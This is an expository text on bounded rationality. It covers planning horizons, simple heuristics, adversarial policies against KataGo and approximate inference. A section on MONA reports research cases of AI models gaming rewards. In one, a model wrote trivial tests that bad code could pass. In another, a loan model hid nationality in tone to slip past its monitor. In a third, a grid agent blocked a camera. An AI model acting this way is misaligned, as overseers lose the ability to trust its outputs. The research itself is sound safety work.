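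Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguished two discount factors. The evaluation discount γ_eval is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards actually matter. The guidance discount γ is the one the agent plans with, and the agent can set it lower. The usual reason for setting it lower was to save computing time, but Jiang and colleagues showed that this can also produce better decisions, even when computation is unlimited.

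### The planning-loss bound

Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has tried every action in every state n times. It plans with the guidance discount γ in its estimated model. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon and H_eval = 1/(1 − γ_eval) the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy in the real environment is at most

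$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{eval}} - H) \;+\; 2\,R_{\max}\,H^2\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\,|\Pi_{\gamma}|\,|S|\,|A|\,/\,\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the loss from ignoring the future. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so this term is 90 R_max. It shrinks as γ rises and reaches zero at γ = γ_eval.

The second term is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon because one wrong prediction can throw off the agent's estimate of future rewards by up to a whole horizon's worth, and the same error can recur at every step. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data.

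|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal, given the rewards, if the agent knew nothing about the transitions. With γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which always takes the highest immediate reward, and errors in the model cannot affect it. Jiang and colleagues proved that raising γ never removes a policy from this set and, except in trivial cases, eventually expands it to at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies. That is 256 for ten states and two actions. With more policies to choose from, the planner is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the remedy is the same as in curve-fitting: with little data, choose from a smaller set.

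The size of the bound is less useful than its shape. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated |Π_γ| for random problems with ten states and two actions, and their formula gives about 20 policies at γ = 0.99. If one holds the number at 20 and sets R_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound for a planning horizon of H steps becomes roughly

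$$100 - H + \frac{4.75\,H^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound is lowest at H = √n/9.5, where n is the number of trials of each action in each state. That is about 11 steps for 10,000 trials, 32 steps for 90,000 and the full 100 steps for about 900,000. But with 10,000 trials the lowest value is still about 95, and no policy could lose more than 100. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is far too loose for choosing one.

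### An example with numbers

Suppose a warehouse robot has to choose between two routes. Each route brings an immediate payoff and then commits the robot to an aisle for 20 steps. The true average payoff per step follows a bell curve across aisles, with a standard deviation of 1. Within an aisle, the payoffs from individual steps vary around that aisle's average with a standard deviation of 3. The robot has sampled each aisle n times.

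With few samples, an aisle's high average is often due to luck. Bayes' rule corrects for this by keeping only a fraction n/(n + 9) of the observed difference between the two aisles. Over 20 steps, an observed difference of 1 per step gives an expected total difference of 20n/(n + 9). A robot that treats the averages as exact will make exactly the same choices if it counts only 20n/(n + 9) steps instead of 20.

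| Samples of each aisle | Fraction of the observed difference to keep | Best planning horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 171 | 0.95 | 19 |

Suppose route A gives 6 more reward immediately, but the aisle on route B has averaged 1 more per step over three samples of each. A robot that plans all 20 steps estimates that B is better by 14 and chooses it. But the expected advantage of B's aisle is only 0.25 per step, or 5 in total, so A is better by 1. A robot that plans five steps ahead chooses A. If the observed difference is still 1 after nine samples of each, the best horizon is 10 steps and B is better by 4.

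Here the short horizon replaces a prior. A robot that applied Bayes' rule could plan all 20 steps and do just as well. The substitution is exact only because the robot knows both aisles equally well. If it had sampled one aisle 100 times and the other once, it would need to trust one average more than the other, which a single horizon does not allow. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by learning how large the model's accumulated errors are around each state and setting the horizon there accordingly. Agents using this method learned good policies considerably faster than the alternatives tested.

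### The first experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. The agent received between 5 and 50 records of ten random steps each, built a model from them, and planned with guidance discounts from 0 to 0.99. Loss fell and then rose as the guidance discount increased. The best guidance discount grew with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average, which corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100.

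These problems probably favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five states picked at random, so the effects of a choice fade quickly and the agent loses little by ignoring them. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, examined agents with accurate models, for which a shorter horizon can only do harm. The amount of harm depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions.

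The 2015 experiments also tested UCT, the tree search from the last section, on a task called RockSample. The program had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move, so its estimates of future outcomes were still inaccurate. It always earned the most with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

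Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a planning horizon. The agent builds a model from part of its data, plans with several discounts, and checks the resulting policies against a model built from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every amount of data. But the check is itself biased, because a model built from a few observations makes the world look more predictable than it is and may overstate the value of short-sighted policies.

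Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the main result and called the problem "planner overfitting". They also found other ways to reduce it. In one, the agent plans as if a fraction of its future actions will be random, which stops it from relying on long, precise sequences that work only in the model. The best amount of randomness fell as data increased, producing almost a mirror image of the earlier curves. Using simpler policies also helped.

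Better prior knowledge lengthens the best planning horizon, as more data does. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a series of related tasks and let it use what it had learned from earlier ones. In a ten-state test problem, mixing more of the correct prior into the estimated model reduced the loss and made it worthwhile to plan further ahead, with no extra observations from the task itself.

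A short horizon also does less harm if the agent has some estimate of the value beyond it. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) illustrates this with a row of ten states in which the best policy is always to move right, despite a penalty along the way. Halving the agent's discount factor of 0.9 makes it too short-sighted to follow this policy. Adding an estimate of later value restores the correct behaviour, even if the estimate comes from watching an agent that moves at random. The random agent collects little reward, but its results are enough to tell which direction is better. An estimate based on the short-sighted policy does not correct the error.

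### Planning with learned world models in 2026

Current systems learn world models with neural networks instead of tables of counts, but they face the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) presents such a model for controlling simulated robots. At each step, the planner generates 128 possible action sequences, scores them with the model, and uses the best 16 to guide the next round. After six rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again from a fresh observation. It normally plans six steps ahead and estimates the value of everything after that.

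An experiment with this system kept the trained model fixed and varied only the planning horizon. The table also shows how the model's prediction error grows if it receives no new observations.

| Task | Error after 3 steps | Error after 20 steps | Best horizon | Reward at 6 steps | Reward at 20 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 0.77 | 7.30 | 12 | 58.9 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
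| Cheetah (run) | 1.21 | 9.45 | 14 | 184.4 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher (touch a target) | 1.28 | 14.05 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger (spin an object) | 0.72 | 11.55 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. On three of them, the agent earned less at 20 steps than at 6, although planning took more than three times as long. It earned more at 20 steps only on the task with the smallest long-range error. The size of the error doesn't fully explain the results, though, since the agent lost far less on Reacher than on Finger, despite Reacher's larger error.

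Some of the damage may come from the search rather than the model. The planner still tried 128 sequences per round, although a 20-step sequence contains more than three times as many actions as a six-step one. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

Model error can affect choices, though. In another test, two models ranked the same 64 action sequences in each of 600 situations. The HaM-World model ranked the best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, an established system with larger errors over short horizons. A planner can work with inaccurate scores as long as the best plan still scores highest, but the order is more likely to change with longer predictions.

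### Simple rules and extreme priors

Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules, mentioned in the first section, rests on the same trade-off. In 2009, he and Henry Brighton argued that ignoring information can improve judgment even when using it would take no time or effort. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect.

Most of the evidence concerns two rules, tallying and take-the-best. Suppose someone has to judge which of two houses sold for more, using cues such as living space, age and number of bedrooms. Tallying counts how many cues favour each house and ignores how informative they are. Take-the-best compares the houses on the most reliable cue and moves on to the next one only if they are equal on it. Linear regression estimates a weight for every cue and allows for overlap between cues, such as the tendency of larger houses to have more bedrooms.

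Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed data on 22 houses and ten cues. After learning from 20 comparisons, the simple rule take-the-best predicted new comparisons better than regression did, but after 100, regression was better. Take-the-best has a bias that more data cannot remove, but noise affects regression more when there is little data.

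Parpart and colleagues accept that such effects occur but dispute the explanation. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where X contains the cues and y the outcomes. The first part measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that expects weights near zero, and a larger θ means a stronger prior. With θ = 0, the method is ordinary regression.

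Suppose one also knows the direction of each cue in advance, for instance that more living space never lowers the price. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the relative weights matter when comparing two houses, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is tallying. A different prior, which suppresses information about the overlap between cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way. Both rules therefore behave like Bayesian inference with a prior so strong that no amount of data can change certain assumptions.

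Models with weaker priors than the simple rules form a continuous range between those rules and regression. Parpart and colleagues tested this range on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to support simple rules, and priors of intermediate strength gave the best predictions on all 20. On this evidence, simple rules do well because their assumptions roughly fit the environment, and it is better to give uncertain information less weight than to discard it. In the earlier robot example, it was likewise better to give three samples of an aisle a quarter of their full weight than to ignore them.

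This undermines the claim that ignoring information is best even when computation is unlimited, but it does not show that a bounded agent should give up simple rules. The best strength for the prior can be read from the test results, but an agent has to choose it before seeing them. Intermediate models also require more calculation. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be intractable for the brain, in which case simple rules could be an efficient approximation.

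### Short horizons as a safety measure

A short horizon can also protect against a badly specified reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it may learn to do so in ways its designers never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. More data doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that correctly predicts the effect of blocking a camera can exploit that effect more easily.

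Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training reinforces an action for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA sets the discount factor to zero, so later rewards have no influence. To keep the agent from becoming useless at longer tasks, an overseer judges how much each action is likely to help later on, and adds this judgment to the immediate reward:

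$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a\left[\,r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The agent's foresight comes from the overseer's predictions rather than what worked in practice. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to take a step whose only benefit is making a later reward easier to obtain improperly, even if nobody would notice the trick.

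In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same feedback.

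A second experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked the rewriting, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

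The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could collect the reward twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it behaved as intended, while longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task well, but Farquhar and colleagues still found one that avoided the hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports reproducing the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in this environment.

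The protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each task, and approval depended on the result. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy by hinting at nationality, and the hack returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected test answers. It also does not guarantee that the agent will make no harmful long-term plans, because it removes only one incentive for them and the model may have acquired others elsewhere in its training.

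Training an agent this way also limits its performance, because it will not learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, even if the strategy is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward is winning, so a surprising move that makes winning more likely is a good move. When the reward is flawed, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a surprising strategy that earns a high reward is a good one or exploits the flaw.

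In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They suggested the method may be necessary, though not sufficient, once systems are too capable for people to detect or correct important kinds of reward hacking.

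## Go programs that play above human level and lose to one strategy

The best Go programs combine two shortcuts, a search that stops early and a learned estimate of what lies beyond it. They play better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to play against KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The opponent beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses to amateurs.

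### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling them all.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network learns both from games that KataGo plays against itself. The value output is an approximate belief, because an ideal player would know whether the position is won.

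KataGo then runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which the bonus for rarely tried moves also depends on the policy output. When it is KataGo's turn at a position x in the tree, the search moves on to the position c with the highest

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

where V̄(c) is the average value estimate in the part of the tree that starts at c, S counts the positions in such a part, π(c) is the policy output's probability for the move, and α sets the weight of exploration. Suppose S(x) is 1,001 and α is 1. An untried move gets a bonus of 12.6 if the policy output gives it a probability of 40%, but only 0.03 at a probability of 0.1%. This saves a great deal of time when the network is right, and hides good moves when it is wrong.

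Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond 128 visits per move.

### Training an opponent against a fixed copy

The new opponent learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. In its own search, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions, then versions with more search.

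The first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A Go game ends when both players pass, and this opponent led KataGo into positions where it passed too early. At that point KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but was one move away from losing by about 86. The opponent's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points, so the positions were not too hard for a neural network to evaluate. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

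A second opponent, trained against the modified KataGo, found a different strategy. The opponent places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a large ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo usually has simple ways to save the ring, and a person who has played for a few months might find them. But KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

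David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking the ring by changing a single stone could greatly alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the change hardly affected the game.

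| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100 |
| 4,096 | 97 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 10 million | 72 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

### Why more search helps so little

The ring is present in nearly every position the search examines before the capture, and the network overrates it each time. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove this bias. To correct it, the search has to reach positions where the loss of the ring is obvious.

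Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Those games were against an earlier version of the opponent, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps take more moves to complete. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Even at 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions the researchers tested from games it had lost at 1 million.

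This resembles the horizon effect in chess, except that here the opponent's training pushes the loss out of the program's sight.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

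In ordinary play, the human is the one who gets the head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Even so, most observers had expected Shin to lose.

The trained opponent ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS. Without retraining, it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the best human players almost never beat. People have also used the ring strategy to defeat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

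### Three attempted repairs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each repaired program. The table also includes an earlier result from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 version. The last column compares the computing used to train the opponent with that used to train the program.

| Repaired program | New attack | Program's visits | Opponent's wins (%) | Relative training cost (%) |
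|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Same, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Same, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Same with newer positions, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Same with newer positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
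| Different network design | ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

Wu made the first defence, starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings from December 2022. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 400 test games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. After further training, the opponent began to win again. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two newer attacks. Against the next version, the win rate of one fell from 65% to 3% and that of the other from 91% to zero, but Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent that won with a larger ring.

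One of those newer attacks, described in *Beyond the Board* (2024), does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and the opponent uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost.

Pelrine has also beaten the December 2023 version by hand when it played without search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, more search makes this harder because the attack must be more precise.

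For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents but not the newest one. The new rings differed in size, location and contents, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

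This defence made attacks require more compute. Two opponents trained from other starting points won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this leads to a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at the level of top professionals but still lost to rings. The original opponent, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A hybrid of the two designs, built by another group, handled ring positions better but remained vulnerable.

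Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so its training may never correct its errors in evaluating them.

### Average strength and exploitability

Let d(x) be how often a position x comes up, and e(x) the program's average loss from misjudging it. Its overall loss is then

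$$\sum_x d(x)\,e(x)$$

Suppose a decisive ring arises in one ordinary game out of 10,000 and the program always loses that game. It then loses 0.01% of its games to this weakness, too few to show up in a normal rating. An opponent who seeks out rings leaves e(x) unchanged but raises d(x) to nearly one per game. People had used KataGo for about three years, both to play against and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

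The usual measure of worst-case quality is exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent σ does against a program π than perfect play on both sides would allow:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here u is the opponent's expected result and v is the result of perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. If an opponent wins 97% of games, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47. The true figure could be higher, because nobody can search all possible opponents.

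This measure is too strict to be very useful for comparing Go programs. No Go program plays perfectly, so an opponent with unlimited computing could find mistakes in any of them. Tseng and colleagues instead ask how much computing it takes to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. For a share of 50%, it never takes more than was used to train the program itself, since an identical copy would win half the time. The ring attacks on KataGo took far less computing than KataGo's own training.

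The transformer program and a convolutional program trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original ring opponent as they got stronger. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in a very early version of KataGo, which lost less often to one of the opponent's intermediate strategies than stronger versions did. The early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Better players make fewer unnecessary moves, so they lose this accidental protection.

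### Is such a program bounded-optimal?

KataGo's 2022 version is not bounded-optimal even without hostile opponents, because the same machine could run later networks that play better with a similar amount of compute. Those networks also resist the original attack, so hardware limits did not make that particular error unavoidable.

Other repairs do involve a trade-off. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo won only 34% of its games against the 2022 version at equal search. Suppose a designer must choose between these two programs, and some opponents will be ordinary players as strong as the 2022 version while the rest will use the original ring attack. The 2022 version wins 50% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against ring attackers, while the repaired program wins 34% and, say, 97%. The repaired program is then the better choice if ring attackers make up more than about 15%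 of opponents. If the attackers can retrain against whichever program the designer picks, the repaired program wins only 41% of its games against them, and the threshold rises to about 30%.

Retraining also raises a problem for the definition. Russell and Subramanian compare programs in a fixed set of environments, but if an opponent is trained against whichever program is chosen, each candidate faces a different environment. The designer then has to judge each program by its results against the most effective opponent that an attacker could afford to train against it, and the ranking may change with the attacker's budget.

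Tseng and colleagues likewise define robustness relative to an environment, because no program can succeed in some environments. For example, they imagine a nearly all-powerful opponent that defeats every program but resigns as soon as it detects a human move. The attacks on KataGo are different because an amateur can defend against them virtually every time, for instance by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring falls.

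## Replacing a full set of beliefs with a simpler one

KataGo reduces what it has learned about a position to a single number, its estimated chance of winning. An agent that is uncertain about many things needs more than one number, but the exact posterior is usually too hard to compute. The agent can instead use a simpler set of probabilities that approximates the posterior, and act as if they were correct. Whether this makes its choices worse depends on what the simplification leaves out.

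### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the updating of beliefs into a search. The designer picks a family Q of distributions that are easy to store and calculate with, such as all those in which the unknowns are independent. A program then looks for the member q that is closest to the true posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_\theta q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid D)}$$

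Here θ is a complete state of the world and D is the evidence. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The program can compare how close each candidate q is to the posterior without computing the posterior. The hard part of Bayes' rule is the denominator, the overall probability of the evidence, because it is a sum over every possible state. This denominator is the same for every q, so the program can leave it out of the comparison.

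Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross two aisles. Each crossing takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Both times depend on how busy the warehouse is, so they have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The true posterior is a two-variable bell curve, or Gaussian, but the robot can only hold beliefs in which the two times are independent. The best such beliefs have the correct averages. If v₁ and v₂ are their variances, the divergence is, apart from a constant,

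$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v_1 + v_2}{1-\rho^2} - \ln v_1 - \ln v_2\right]$$

This is smallest when both variances equal 1 − ρ² = 0.19, whereas the true variances are 1. The variances shrink because KL(q‖p) heavily penalises any probability on combinations that the posterior almost rules out, such as a slow first crossing and a fast second one. Independent beliefs can avoid these combinations only by concentrating near the average.

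The robot's battery lasts 23 minutes. Running out of power on the way carries a penalty of 150, and recharging before the trip carries a penalty of 5. The true variance of the total time is 3.8, which gives the robot a 6.2% chance of running out. Setting off without recharging therefore has an expected penalty of 9.3, so the ideal agent recharges. Under the simplified beliefs, the variance of the total is 0.38 and the risk is about one in two million. The robot therefore sets off without recharging, and it makes the same mistake whenever the situation recurs.

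Simplifying the beliefs doesn't change a choice that depends only on the average. If the robot has plenty of power and wants the quicker route, it might compare the two aisles with a corridor that always takes 21 minutes. It expects the aisles to take 20 minutes under either set of beliefs, so it chooses them, as the ideal agent would.

### The opposite measure of closeness

Swapping the two distributions gives KL(p‖q), which penalises q for assigning too little probability to states that are likely under the posterior. The closest independent beliefs then have the right variance for each crossing, but their joint distribution is too spread out because it gives too much probability to one crossing being slow and the other fast.

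| | Exact posterior | Closest by KL(q‖p) | Closest by KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each crossing | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of the total | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 23 minutes | 6.2% | under 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| Chance that the crossings differ by over 1 minute | 2.5% | 10% | 48% |
| Decision | recharge | set off | set off |

Beliefs that are too spread out overall can still be too narrow about the one quantity that matters. Here they give too low a variance for the total, because they leave out the fact that both crossings tend to be slow on the same day. Under these beliefs, the expected cost of setting off appears to be 2.5, so the robot again fails to recharge.

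### Fitting the beliefs to the decision

According to *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, a simplification can fail because the family contains no good approximation or because the method does not select one. The robot's error is of the second kind. Independent beliefs with a variance of 1.9 for each crossing would give the total its correct variance of 3.8 and lead the robot to recharge, but neither divergence selects them.

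Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed judging an approximation by the decision it leads to. Let h_q be the act with the lowest expected loss under q, and R_p(h) the expected loss of act h under the true posterior. The best approximation is then

$$q_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmin}_{q \in Q} R_p(h_q)$$

In one example, the operator of a nuclear plant doesn't know its exact temperature. Shutting the plant down causes a moderate loss, while running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The operator's posterior over the temperature has a large peak at safe values and a small one near the critical temperature, but the operator has to approximate it with a single bell curve.

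Suppose the large peak has a probability of 95% and lies at 300 degrees, and the small one lies at 360, each with a standard deviation of 10. The critical temperature is 350, and a meltdown is 100 times as bad as a shutdown, so the operator should shut the plant down if the risk exceeds 1%. The true risk is 4.2%. Minimising KL(q‖p) produces a curve that covers only the large peak and puts the risk at practically zero. Minimising KL(p‖q) produces a broader curve with the same mean and variance as the posterior, but it still puts the risk at only 0.2%. Any curve that puts the risk above 1% leads to the right decision, even if it describes the temperature badly.

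R_p depends on the exact posterior, which the agent cannot compute, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues used an indirect method that alternates between choosing an act and refitting the beliefs, weighting each state by the utility of that act. They tested it on 100 artificial classification problems, scoring decisions from 0 (as good as exact inference) to 1 (the worst possible). When the loss from a false positive was 19% of the loss from a false negative, the method averaged 0.0084, compared with 0.0099 for the crude approximation it was built on. Expectation propagation, a standard method closer to minimising KL(p‖q), scored 0.0011 without taking the losses into account. A more accurate general approximation helped much more here than fitting a poor one to the decision. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) later combined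 the two ideas.

Beliefs fitted to one decision can also be misleading for another. The robot recharges correctly because it gives each crossing a variance of 1.9, but the same variance leads it to estimate a 61% chance that the crossings differ by more than a minute, when the true chance is 2.5%. It may also have to refit its beliefs whenever prices change, while an exact posterior could be used for any decision.

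### Simplifying after every observation

With exact updating, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the agent's final beliefs, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihoods and the product is the same in any order. The order can affect them if the agent simplifies its beliefs between observations.

Suppose the robot has two motors, each with an independent 10% chance of a fault, and a warning light that comes on exactly when at least one motor is faulty. When the light comes on, the probability of a fault rises to 53% for each motor. The light also means that if the left motor is fine, the right one must be faulty, but the robot loses this connection because it stores the two probabilities as independent. If an inspection then clears the left motor, the robot leaves the right motor's fault probability at 53% instead of raising it to 100%.

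If the inspection comes first, the robot already knows the left motor is fine by the time the light comes on, and correctly concludes that the right one is faulty. The same two facts lead it to assign a 53% probability to a fault in the right motor in one order and 100% in the other. An agent may need information it discarded early to interpret a later observation.

Giving the prior too little weight at each step also creates order effects, as Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) point out in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a hypothesis and receives two observations, one that should multiply the odds by ten and one that should divide them by ten. Exact updating ends at a probability of 50% in either order. A person who takes the square root of the existing odds before each update ends at 24% if the favourable evidence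 comes first and 76% if it comes last.

### Learning to infer from common cases

An agent that faces many similar problems can train a neural network to compute an approximate posterior directly from the prior and the evidence. One long period of training replaces a separate search for each problem. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed that people do something similar, and that this explains why people's errors seem to contradict each other.

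In some experiments, people gave too little weight to evidence. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students told subjects about bags filled mostly with red or mostly with blue poker chips, drew some chips from one bag, and asked how likely it was to be each type. Subjects changed their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. In other experiments, people neglected the prior, as in the cab problem. Kahneman and Tversky described a man named Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. They told one group that Jack came from a sample of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and gave the other group the reverse figures. The first group's average answer was 55%, and the second group's was 50%. If 50% was right for the second group, the first should have said 84%.

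Both errors fit a generalised version of Bayes' rule, which Dasgupta (2019) discusses in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)^{\alpha_L}\,P(h)^{\alpha_P}$$

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Lowering α_L reduces the effect of the evidence, and lowering α_P reduces the effect of the prior. In the first section's alarm example, where the correct posterior is 9.2%, setting α_L to 0.5 gives 3.1%, so the robot wrongly skips the repair. Setting α_P to 0.5 instead gives 50%.

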